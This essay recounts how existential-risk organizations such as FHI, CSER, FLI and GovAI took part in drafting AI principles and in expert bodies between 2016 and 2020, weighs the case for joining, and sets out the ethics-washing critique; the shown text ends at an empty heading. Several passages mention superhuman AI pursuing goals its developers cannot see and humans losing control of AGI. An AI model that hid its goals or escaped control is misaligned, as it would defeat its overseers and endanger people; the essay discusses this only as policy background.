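# Existential-risk organizations in AI principle drafting and multistakeholder bodies, 2016–2020

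## The organizations, the bodies they joined and the forms of taking part

AI principles are short, non-binding statements of how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. Between 2016 and 2020, governments, companies and professional societies published dozens of them. They also set up expert groups and multistakeholder bodies (made up of companies, officials, academics and campaigners) to debate what these statements should contain. A few of the organizations that took part had been founded to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Their founders considered advanced AI one of its main sources. Four organizations did most of this work: the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)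 and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford. GovAI developed within FHI.

People in the field divided concerns about AI into near-term and long-term. Near-term concerns covered harms from existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and a lack of transparency. Long-term concerns covered systems far more capable than any that then existed, and the possibility that humans would lose control of them. Such systems would include artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can.

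The four organizations worked on AI because of long-term concerns, but the labels "near-term" and "long-term" are a poor guide to what they asked of governments. When researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) advised the European Union on its ethics guidelines, for instance, they drew on a report about the malicious use of AI, which is a danger even without superhuman machines. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, called the divide "a mistake" in a 2019 article quoted in CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019). *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, also from the University of Cambridge, argued for studying "mid-term" issues, for which AI researchers would have to help work out which futures are technically plausible.

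### Four organizations and a neighbour

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI, the oldest of these organizations, in 2005, at first for three years, with funding from the technology writer James Martin. Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he warns "will not be unbiased, nor complete". He writes that the institute began with three salaried researchers besides the director and that much of its early work was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became the main focus after 2009, when one chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014).

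The book's success brought in much larger sums. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what the Oxford Martin School, a reinsurance company and private donors had provided in total over the institute's first decade. Staff numbers peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic, so FHI was at its largest in the years when most of the principles appeared. The university's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and much of the 2018 grant went unspent. The faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, a date its closing statement confirms.

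The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of FHI's turn towards policy. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, joined FHI in 2017 to start a Governance of AI Program. By GovAI's own account, he founded it in 2018 as the successor to that programme and to an earlier group at Yale. It grew into FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit.

The two sides give different but compatible explanations for the departure, both involving university rules. Sandberg writes that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions". The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) said when it announced the change that the team left because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered Dafoe a senior job and the university would not let him hold both posts. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page puts Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI at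 nearly $3 million by July 2022, far more than any other funder it lists. GovAI and its forerunner were part of FHI for nearly all of the period from 2016 to 2020, so treating GovAI and FHI as separate organizations in those years would be double counting.

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. They announced it before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Tallinn supplied the seed money, and *CSER funding update* names two private donors who later added to it. The centre gained firmer support in 2019, when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced in *Fundraising Success* a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching gifts,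 to fund it through to 2024.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has always had a wider scope than AI, and also studies engineered pathogens, climate change and the loss of species. In September 2019 it reported hiring five people, none of whom had AI in their job title. Its AI policy work depended on a few researchers whose names recur throughout its reports: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield and Jess Whittlestone.

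FLI is not part of a university. Its board members founded it in May 2014, with a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*. Volunteers led by co-founder Victoria Krakovna ran it at first. It aimed to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, and from the start it organized, campaigned and gave out grants. Elon Musk funded its first grant programme, worth $10 million, in 2015.

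The present size of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a poor guide to its size in 2016–2020. Its *About us* page lists more than 20 full-time staff, and its *Finances* page puts 2024 spending at about $17 million. That money comes largely from a 2021 gift by the computer programmer Vitalik Buterin, the institute's largest donor "by far". FLI says it takes no money from large technology companies or from firms trying to build AGI.

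These organizations shared people and funders, so a government that heard from two or three of the four in the same consultation was hearing from one small circle. Tallinn co-founded CSER and has sat on FLI's board since it began. Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator before he became CSER's first executive director. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's first round of grants, and an FLI fund appears among CSER's donors.

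Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) does not belong to this group, though it is easily confused with it. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained that CSER had developed the proposal but that CFI would be a "stand-alone centre" with a broader remit, including near-term questions. CFI opened in October 2016 on a ten-year grant of £10 million, according to *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* by its director, Huw Price, who also co-founded CSER.

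The two centres also had overlapping staff. Whittlestone was a postdoctoral researcher at CFI while CSER listed her among its new researchers. From 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh co-directed CSER and led AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of the two centres.

The overlap makes it hard to say who deserves credit. CSER's reports include advice to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the British government's advisory body on AI. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits CFI with getting AI governance into that body's remit, and quotes a senior civil servant saying that Cave "heavily shaped" its early programme. An official's praise is better evidence than a centre's description of its own success, but this praise is for CFI, and counting it as credit for the existential-risk organizations would overstate what they achieved.

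### The boom in principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Later writers usually cite this count. Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34. African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies.

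The 84 documents include company web pages, a report by a House of Lords committee, several annual reports from one research institute and two editions of the same engineering society's guidelines. Two of the 84, FLI's AI Principles and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, carry the name of an existential-risk organization. FHI and CSER issued the second in 2018 with OpenAI and others, and it is more a threat assessment than a set of principles. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarizes a wider search that found 112 documents from 25 countries.

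No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency came closest, with 73, followed by justice and fairness with 68, and responsibility and the avoidance of harm with 60 each. Jobin and her colleagues sorted the principles under eleven headings, none of which concerns loss of human control or risks to humanity as a whole. Any mention of these would most naturally fall under avoidance of harm, along with ordinary product safety and data security. The count therefore shows how large the boom was, but not how many of the documents touched on long-term concerns.

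On Jobin and colleagues' reading, so many bodies wrote principles at once because governments were responding to public worry about job losses, misuse, bias and a lack of accountability. National and international bodies appointed expert committees to advise them. Economic hopes also mattered, as public-sector texts in the 112-document collection gave disproportionate space to growth and employment.

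For companies, the usual explanation is that they hoped to head off strict regulation by regulating themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* repeats this conclusion from a global review of the documents. It also repeats the review's caution, which is often left out, that where a document did not state its motive, the reviewers had to make a best guess from who wrote it and where it came from. The self-regulation motive is therefore partly the reviewers' inference. It is plausible, but few companies would have put it in writing.

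### Five ways to take part

An outside organization could approach these texts from five positions, and they differed greatly in how much say they gave over the wording.

An organization has the most control over a text when it calls the meeting and writes the text itself, because it chooses the guests, runs the drafting and decides when the text is finished. FLI did this in January 2017, when it held a conference at Asilomar in California and drew up the Asilomar AI Principles from it. Such a text binds nobody, though, and the convener then has to find people to adopt it.

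A personal appointment to an official expert group gives less control over the text, but the text matters more. Members see drafts early and can contest individual sentences. The European Commission appointed Tallinn to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which it set up in June 2018. He held the seat personally, and neither CSER nor FLI had one. An appointee need not take instructions from an organization he helped to found, and the organization cannot claim his position as its own. Tallinn was also only one of 52 members, all chosen by the Commission.

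An organization can also join a standing body under its own name. FHI became a member of the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016 to develop good practice. Membership gives access to meetings and working groups, whose work is often several steps away from a finished text. In early 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh attended a PAI meeting and helped its working group on safety-critical AI put together several project proposals. The body must still agree to a proposal before anyone writes the document.

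Written comment is the easiest way to take part and the weakest, because anyone can answer an open consultation and the drafters can ignore the answers. Belfield and Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) commented on the AI HLEG's draft ethics guidelines. CSER told its management board in spring 2019 that this "helped influence" the final version, and by September it said that the guidelines "reflected" the advice. Neither report identifies a passage that changed. CSER and FHI researchers also wrote to the United Nations' High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which featured their paper at an online town hall as one of five chosen from more than 150. The selection is good evidence that someone read the paper, but it doesn't establish that anyone acted on it.

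A comment can also aim to keep a text as it is, in which case its success can't be seen in the wording. In 2020 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported a submission on compulsory testing of high-risk AI by independent centres, in which its researchers mainly asked officials not to weaken the proposal.

The fifth position, official "champion", begins after the text is written. FLI became civil-society co-champion for recommendation 3C, on the global governance of AI, in the UN Secretary-General's work on digital cooperation. A champion helps organize the discussion of how to carry out a recommendation. It has little influence on the recommendation's wording but possibly a good deal on what happens next.

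A lot of policy work fits none of these. Sandberg lists eight FHI researchers whom the UK Parliament invited to speak, and CSER's reports describe many workshops and private meetings with officials. These contacts may well have mattered, but they gave the organizations no formal role in drafting.

The table lists dated cases from the organizations' own published records: FLI's timeline, Sandberg's history and CSER's two 2019 reports. CSER often gives no exact day, so for some cases the table gives the period the report covers. Tallinn's seat and FHI's membership of PAI are not in those records, so the table omits them. The last column shows whether people took part as individuals or on behalf of an organization.

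| Date | Body or process | Who took part | Form | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar conference | FLI; FHI members attended | Convening and drafting | Organization (FLI) |
| November 2018 – April 2019 | UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation | Luke Kemp, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zoe Cremer | Written comment | Researchers of CSER and FHI |
| November 2018 – April 2019 | AI HLEG | Belfield, Avin | Written comment on the draft guidelines | Researchers of CSER |
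| November 2018 – April 2019 | PAI | Ó hÉigeartaigh | Meeting and working group | Researcher of CSER |
| November 2018 – April 2019 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidelines of the engineering society IEEE | Several CSER researchers, among thousands of experts | Contributions to the text | **Personal** |
| November 2018 – April 2019 | Global AI Governance Forum, Dubai | Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of 50 invited experts | Discussion | **Personal** |
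| April – September 2019 | CDEI | Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin, Belfield | One-day workshop | Researchers of CSER and CFI |
| April – September 2019 | OECD 2019 Forum (the OECD is a club of mostly rich countries) | Whittlestone | Talk on AI ethics principles | **Personal**, as a speaker |
| June 2019 by FLI's dating; the UN published its Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in June 2020 | UN digital cooperation, recommendation 3C | FLI | Co-champion | Organization |
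| June 2020 | European Commission | FLI, with more than 120 signatories | Open letter on future AI capabilities | Organization |

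## The argument for taking part

Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford made the case for joining these bodies piecemeal, in papers that appeared between 2018 and 2020. Assembled, it has five premises:

1. The norms that governments and companies accept early shape the laws and institutions that follow.
2. Near-term and long-term problems share causes and remedies.
3. People must build trust and access before they need them.
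4. A race between developers or between states makes everyone less safe.
5. Outsiders cannot influence any of this.

If all five claims hold, an organization that worries mainly about extinction has good reason to spend time on texts about fairness and transparency. But some of the claims are stronger than others, and the one about outsiders is overstated.

### Writing rules while little is at stake

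*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda written for GovAI, gives the fullest reasons for working on institutions. Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophe. AI could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow. It could tip great powers into war, possibly nuclear war. Superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values could cause extinction. Constant competition could force everyone to give up what they value to keep up. Dafoe treats all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. Markets do little about such harms, and these four would cross borders and generations. He concludes that the right institutions, including norms, are "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them.

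Dafoe also wanted to build the principles that advanced AI will require into today's arrangements early, "while the stakes are relatively low". His example is a promise to share the wealth that AI creates. People care less about gains far in the future, a very rich owner loses little by giving away part of a fortune, and nobody yet knows who the owner will be. A company might therefore sign a promise today that the eventual owner would refuse. He writes that cooperation between states often starts with norms, moves on to weak treaties among a few countries and ends in permanent institutions.

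A promise made easily may not hold, because the winner would have a strong reason to back out once the fortune existed. Dafoe's sequence from norms to institutions also describes cooperation that worked, and gives little indication of how many norms never led to anything. He concedes that unwritten norms tend to be crude and can even encourage the wrong behavior.

One reply is that norms last because people pass them on. *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*, a 2018 forum post, uses the example of workplace accidents. A company that is liable for accidents has a reason to build a culture of safety, new workers absorb it, and the culture may outlast the rule that produced it. If the field that builds AGI grows out of today's AI field, it could inherit today's norms in the same way. This is plausible, but because the example begins with legal liability, it supports binding rules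 at least as well as it supports voluntary principles.

### The bridging argument

The best-known defence of working across the near-term/long-term divide is *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019). They thought each side had practical reasons to take the other's work seriously.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* describes different benefits for people with each kind of concern. Those with long-term concerns gain influence, because policies and collaborations that begin now "could significantly affect long-term outcomes". Those with near-term concerns gain help with forecasting and planning for contingencies. An existential-risk organization can justify a seat on an ethics committee by the influence it gains, and can offer the other members forecasting and planning in return.

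Transparency is one remedy that might help with both current and future systems. A court that cannot see how a program scores prisoners for parole can't tell whether it relies on race or a stand-in for race. Similarly, developers may be unable to tell what goals a much more capable system is pursuing if they cannot see how it reaches its decisions. Research and rules that make parole programs easier to inspect could also help with these later systems. Dafoe made a similar point about security, where he thought many near-term problems looked like "lite" versions of later ones.

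But the overlap is partial. A prisoner seeking parole needs an explanation that a lawyer can contest, while overseers of a superhuman system would need methods that still work when they can't check its reasoning themselves. A committee can write "transparency" into a text with only the parole case in mind, and people with long-term concerns may then count the clause as a success even though it does nothing for them. Meetings on one problem also take time away from the other.

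In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He thought their dispute was the wrong focus and proposed instead grouping people by why they want to develop AI. This gives the two sides common ground, but it doesn't settle which problem a committee should take up first.

### Four dimensions in place of two camps

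In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of CFI argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were causing confusion. They found that writers used the labels for several different things, sometimes within one definition. One author, for example, had defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

They separated four dimensions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is (*capabilities*), how far ahead its effects lie (*impacts*), how well people understand the issue (*certainty*), and how large the harm could be (*extremity*). The first two describe the problem's place in time, and the last two partly explain why a researcher chooses to work on it.

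Surveillance is a good case for applying the scheme because people usually class it as a near-term concern, while Dafoe's list of catastrophes begins with totalitarian rule. The table compares two problems that surveillance raises with loss of control over AGI.

| Dimension | Police cameras that identify the wrong person | A surveillance state that nobody can remove | Loss of control over AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
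| Capabilities | Existing systems | Existing systems at first, then better ones | Far beyond existing systems |
| Impacts | Immediate | Decades or longer | Permanent, if it happens |
| Certainty | Fairly well understood | Speculative | Speculative |
| Extremity | Serious for the people concerned | Catastrophic for whole populations | Possibly extinction |

The surveillance state uses the same technology as the faulty cameras but resembles AGI in most other ways, so the two-camp vocabulary doesn't describe it well. A rule that limits facial recognition could therefore matter to someone who cares only about the long-run future, even without AGI.

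Prunkl and Whittlestone used the first two dimensions to map the field. They placed the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre, in the corner for existing systems and immediate effects. They placed GovAI near the top, among long-term impacts, with work ranging from existing AI to very advanced AI. On that reading, GovAI could advise on current systems without changing its aims. They placed their own work among the medium- and long-term effects of fairly near-term AI, an area they thought others had neglected.

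Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the labels led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity because a survey showed that experts didn't expect it soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it would come soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start working on the problem at that point.

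Their scheme clears up misunderstandings but, as they admitted, does not resolve real conflicts. Extreme risks tend to be uncertain, so prioritizing well-understood problems often conflicts with prioritizing the largest ones. People also disagree about what they owe to future generations, how fast AI will advance, and whether anyone can do useful work on systems that do not exist. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A better vocabulary won't change his mind, but it can help a committee find the clauses that he and Bostrom would both accept. Much of the bridging strategy depends on there being enough of those clauses.

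### What principles cannot do

Critics later accused many of these texts of ethics washing, the use of ethical talk to put off regulation. People close to the strategy had already seen that principles were weak. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), by Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, all at CFI, compared AI with bioethics, where doctors and philosophers had used broad principles for decades. Even the strongest supporters of that approach accepted that principles need an account of how to apply them and balance them when they conflict.

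Their best example is the House of Lords AI committee's position that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Some programs diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but cannot give such an explanation. A hospital must then choose between following the rule, which may lose lives the program would save, and giving up an explanation the committee called essential. Because the principle leaves out this conflict, it does not help the hospital choose.

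Whittlestone and colleagues called such conflicts tensions and picked out four:

- better public services through personal data, against privacy and autonomy
- more accurate predictions, against fair and equal treatment
- personalized services, against solidarity between citizens
- the convenience of automation, against dignity and self-fulfilment

In some cases society can have more of one good only by accepting less of another. That choice is political, and the public should have a say in it. In other cases the conflict comes from the limits of current technology, and research might remove it. Society must then choose between using the technology now, with its drawbacks, and waiting for a better version.

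The authors chose the four tensions for AI as society already used it, so none of them concerns loss of control. The question of how long to hold back a useful system while people make it safer comes closest to the concerns of the existential-risk organizations. It is also the central question about AGI, and hardly anyone could answer it from a list of principles.

Drafters also face an awkward choice between wording broad enough to be adopted and wording precise enough to have an effect. Whittlestone and colleagues observed that almost everyone can accept "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to so little. Company pledges not to build autonomous weapons were specific enough to hold someone to, but they covered only one sector and had many opponents. Drafters of a clause on AGI would face the same choice.

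They also questioned whether the agreement between the lists showed a deep consensus or only that the drafters had read the same papers and borrowed from one another. Borrowing is an opportunity for anyone hoping to influence the texts, since ideas from an early document can spread to later ones. It also means that a phrase can appear in ten documents without ten groups having considered it independently.

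Stephen Cave, one of the four authors, concluded in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’* that "principles alone are not enough". Even *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, a later commentary in favour of principles, does not defend them as a starting point for detailed rules, the role people most often claim for them, and argues that their value lies elsewhere. Whittlestone and colleagues thought that principles had to become standards, codes and finally regulation to be of practical use. If they are right, an organization that helps to write a list of principles and then leaves has no part in the harder work of turning them into rules.

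### Trust before it is needed

Dafoe asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that one big push could produce superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. Governments and companies would need immediate advice on safety, deployment and how to reassure rivals, and advisers whom no official had met would be starting very late.

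Dafoe also argued that international agreement on powerful AI is more likely when the parties see a strong common interest, already trust each other, agree on what counts as compliance and can check it quickly. It also helps if the danger from cheating and the temptation to cheat are both low. He thought AI compared badly with other fields on compliance, checking and cheating. He was more hopeful about common interest, and about trust, because relations between China and the West in August 2018 were "relatively cooperative" by the standards of past arms races.

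Arms control offers some support for taking part. Dafoe suggests studying the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, along with a failure, the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. American and Soviet scientists had been meeting for years before their governments signed the treaty. Those meetings did not produce it by themselves, and two cases are too few to show how often early contact helps.

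Contacts also lapse when officials change jobs or governments lose elections, and a friendship between two researchers does not establish one between their states. The best answer is that an organization can turn personal contacts into something that outlasts them, such as a standing committee, a joint publication or a precedent. This takes more work, since someone has to keep the committee going through years in which nothing urgent happens.

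### Races, and talk of races

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of talking about one. A real race would reward developers for cutting corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. Talk of a race can do damage before any race exists, because a government that believes its rivals are racing has a reason to start.

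Suppose two laboratories could each release a system now or test it for another year. Testing protects everyone, but a laboratory that tests alone may lose first place. If first place is valuable enough, both release now, although both would have preferred that both test. Dafoe identified large gains from being ahead as the defining feature of a race.

Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of the AI company GoodAI warned that developers might ignore safety procedures "or agreements" in order to use a system sooner. The warning appears in their summary of a workshop where GoodAI discussed the problem with Avin, Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Tallinn, and researchers from Japan and China. The bodies writing AI principles hoped to produce such agreements.

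Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's remedy was to promote a more accurate story about what developers gain from each other. *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI* reproduces their example of driverless cars. Proving such a car safe may take more time and money than building one that drives, so manufacturers would all benefit from pooling data on accidents and near-accidents. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw this story taking hold in the Partnership on AI, the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and a 2017 United Nations summit on AI. This links the race argument to taking part, because the bodies were useful both for their documents and as places where competitors got used to working together. The Partnership on AI had some sympathy with the message, and it sponsored the best-paper award that *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared in 2018.

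A year later Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the idea to AGI. His slides, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) put online, describe an ideal of one safe, globally cooperative project that benefits everyone. He listed rhetoric, cooperation, models of openness, global engagement and precedents as things people could already work on. A multistakeholder body could plausibly supply all of these, but none would bind a company that wanted to leave.

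The main weakness of voluntary arrangements is that they "only work to the extent that everyone has an incentive to follow them", as the forum poster wrote in the discussion below the post. In a race, that incentive is missing. Another participant suggested that willing researchers could adopt a code first and governments could turn it into law later. The poster preferred to change the incentives directly, for example through liability for accidents. Dafoe described stronger remedies, from an international agency that sets safety standards, through agencies that check compliance or enforce it, to a single authority that develops the technology itself. He thought the standards agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. Principles could help prepare for such an agency but would not replace it.

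A further difficulty with the argument is that people who fear a race can support opposite policies. Dafoe called it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, though he asked whether this finding was robust. If it is, protecting the leader's margin may improve safety, and he noted that leaders would then arguably do better to stop their capabilities from spreading. That would favour secrecy and export controls over pooled data and joint committees.

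Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that fear of losing an AGI race to China helped drive the American chip export controls of October 2022. It connects that policy with Jason Matheny, among others, who had earlier studied existential risk at FHI. By 2025 the official American plan for AI opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and companies were using the race to argue against regulation. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not an independent check on his earlier work. Still, the change in official language is easy to see, and the cooperative view of AI development did not prevail in Washington.

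This weakens the case for the remedy more than the case for the warning. Transformer argues that China's main AI strategy aims to spread applications through the economy and does not mention AGI, which would make the race partly imaginary and talk of it more harmful. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, adds that AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. If being first brings less advantage than people think, persuading them of that would still make everyone safer, but few of the people who needed persuading sat on ethics committees.

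### Influence from inside

The claim that outsiders have no influence is the weakest of the five. Campaigners, journalists, courts and a company's own staff all change policy without a seat on an expert group, and FLI itself campaigned against autonomous weapons.

A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Members see drafts early, learn which objections matter to whom, and can suggest wording when the group needs it. Dafoe thought that leaders of governments and companies were already asking for guidance while few scholars worked on the subject. In such a new field, a small organization might have much more influence than its size would suggest. But supporters of this version have to show that membership achieved more than campaigning or research would have with the same money and time. They also have to account for the drawbacks of membership, including the respectability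 that a critical organization lends to a body it cannot control.

### The claims that the record can test

Much of the case so far is reasoning about incentives, which could be sound even if the strategy failed in practice. Whether the strategy worked between 2016 and 2020 depends on three factual questions.

Wording about long-term risks has to survive negotiation. Groups of companies, officials and campaigners tend to settle on text that nobody objects to, and someone is likely to object to a sentence about AGI. Comparing drafts with final texts would show whether such a sentence was kept, cut or reduced to a general remark about safety. A clause on testing or human oversight could also serve long-term aims without mentioning them, but its supporters would then need to show that it would have been weaker without their involvement.

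The argument for taking part holds only if seats bring influence. Attendance lists and thanks in a preface are poor evidence of that. A proposal that only one member made and the group then adopted is much better evidence, as is testimony from someone on the other side of the argument.

The argument for taking part depends on contacts lasting. An official who asks for advice once may only be filling a panel. It means more if the same government or company comes back years later, when AI systems are more powerful and the decisions are binding, and then does something it would not otherwise have done.

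## The objection that ethics bodies stood in for regulation

The argument for taking part assumes that ethics bodies were a step towards binding rules. Critics who spoke of "ethics washing" thought that companies used the bodies to delay such rules, and that independent members made this look respectable.

### Ethics as the easy option

Ben Wagner made an early version of the objection in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), crediting the phrase "ethics-washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner, who ran a privacy research lab in Vienna, thought politicians turned to ethics when they were unable or unwilling to regulate, and that companies found it convenient too. He describes a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for DeepMind receiving the health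 data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

Wagner's main example was the European Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he asked why the Commission didn't just apply it. In voluntary guidelines, the Charter's rights would become what he called "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could enforce in court. The Commission hinted that stricter rules might follow but did not say what would trigger them. Companies would probably have to violate the rights often, and in public, before the Commission acted.

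Wagner did not reject ethics altogether. He proposed six tests for a serious ethical framework:

- early and regular participation by outsiders
- independent oversight
- openness about how its authors reach decisions
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for rights
- a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law

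He thought the Commission failed many of them, but he was judging an announcement, since the guidelines did not yet exist. The AI HLEG, the expert group that wrote the guidelines, later held an open consultation and received more than 500 comments. Its final text also explains how the guidelines relate to the law, but it offers no independent oversight of the companies that adopt them.

### Metzinger's verdict on the EU guidelines

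The best-known accusation came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz who represented the European University Association in that group. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published the week the guidelines appeared in April 2019, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" and, in the same sentence, the best in the world on the subject. He added that the United States and China had nothing comparable. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on draft passages, also quotes him as calling the grounding in European fundamental values "excellent" and the choice of abstract principles "at least acceptable".

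Metzinger complained that the group had destroyed the substance beneath those principles, on concrete applications, case studies and long-term risks. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members pressed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

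He also attacked the guidelines' central idea, "trustworthy AI". In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called it "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that a dishonest government with robust, reliable AI would do wrong more effectively. He concluded that the phrase was about developing markets, with ethics as decoration for a large investment strategy.

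A long debate about ethics benefits a company, even if it loses every argument, because no new law disrupts its business while the debate continues. Metzinger accused governments, too, of staging ethics debates for show. He wanted universities and civil society to take the debate back from industry, and he also wanted binding rules.

The group's membership partly supports his account. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company employees among the 52 members, or 26 including representatives of lobbying associations, against four ethicists and ten representatives of consumer and civil-rights organizations. But industry and the other members were not always on opposite sides. Bergmann, who came from a company, helped draft the red lines, and some academics opposed the long-term-risk passage, which was reduced to a footnote.

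### Ochigame and the money

In *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame made the broader charge that technology companies had paid for, and helped to define, a field of "ethical AI" whose conclusions suited them. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. He left in August 2019, when Ito apologized for taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

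He distinguished three possible outcomes for a technology: no legal regulation, with voluntary principles only; moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments; and law that restricts or bans its use. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose bans. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities prohibited facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law with tests for bias. Large firms may prefer mild regulation to none, since they can afford compliance teams more easily than small rivals can. On this view, ethics washing can succeed even when a law passes, if the law only requires companies to improve their software.

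Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI (PAI), which the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 PAI's staff drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of software to assess whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. Ochigame and his colleagues opposed such software outright, but PAI's draft listed minimum requirements for using it responsibly. One colleague wrote that the presence of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", since no non-profit had any power in PAI. Ito himself complained privately that the industry groups "water down stuff we try to say". The final statement added that many experts thought no one should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this a meek concession that PAI's major companies could easily accept, because none of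 them sold the software.

Ochigame's claims about funding are less secure. Ito's projects drew on a fund that MIT and Harvard ran together. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) puts the fund at $26 million. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member, gave $10 million, and another $10 million came from Luminate, which was set up by the group of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, who also funded The Intercept. Yet the fund also gave $500,000 to the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, which campaigned against face surveillance, and the evaluation lists a ban in that state among the results. Ochigame himself cites Somerville, Massachusetts, as a city that passed the kind of law companies opposed. The evaluation relies heavily on grantees' own accounts, so it may overstate their success, but it does show that money from the technology industry sometimes paid for campaigns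 against the technology.

The same fund gave GovAI $250,000 for work that included surveys of AI experts. It gave Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre $252,291 for workshops and research on making algorithms interpretable. The grants place both centres within the network that Ochigame was criticizing, though they do not prove that a donor shaped the results.

### Smuha's defence

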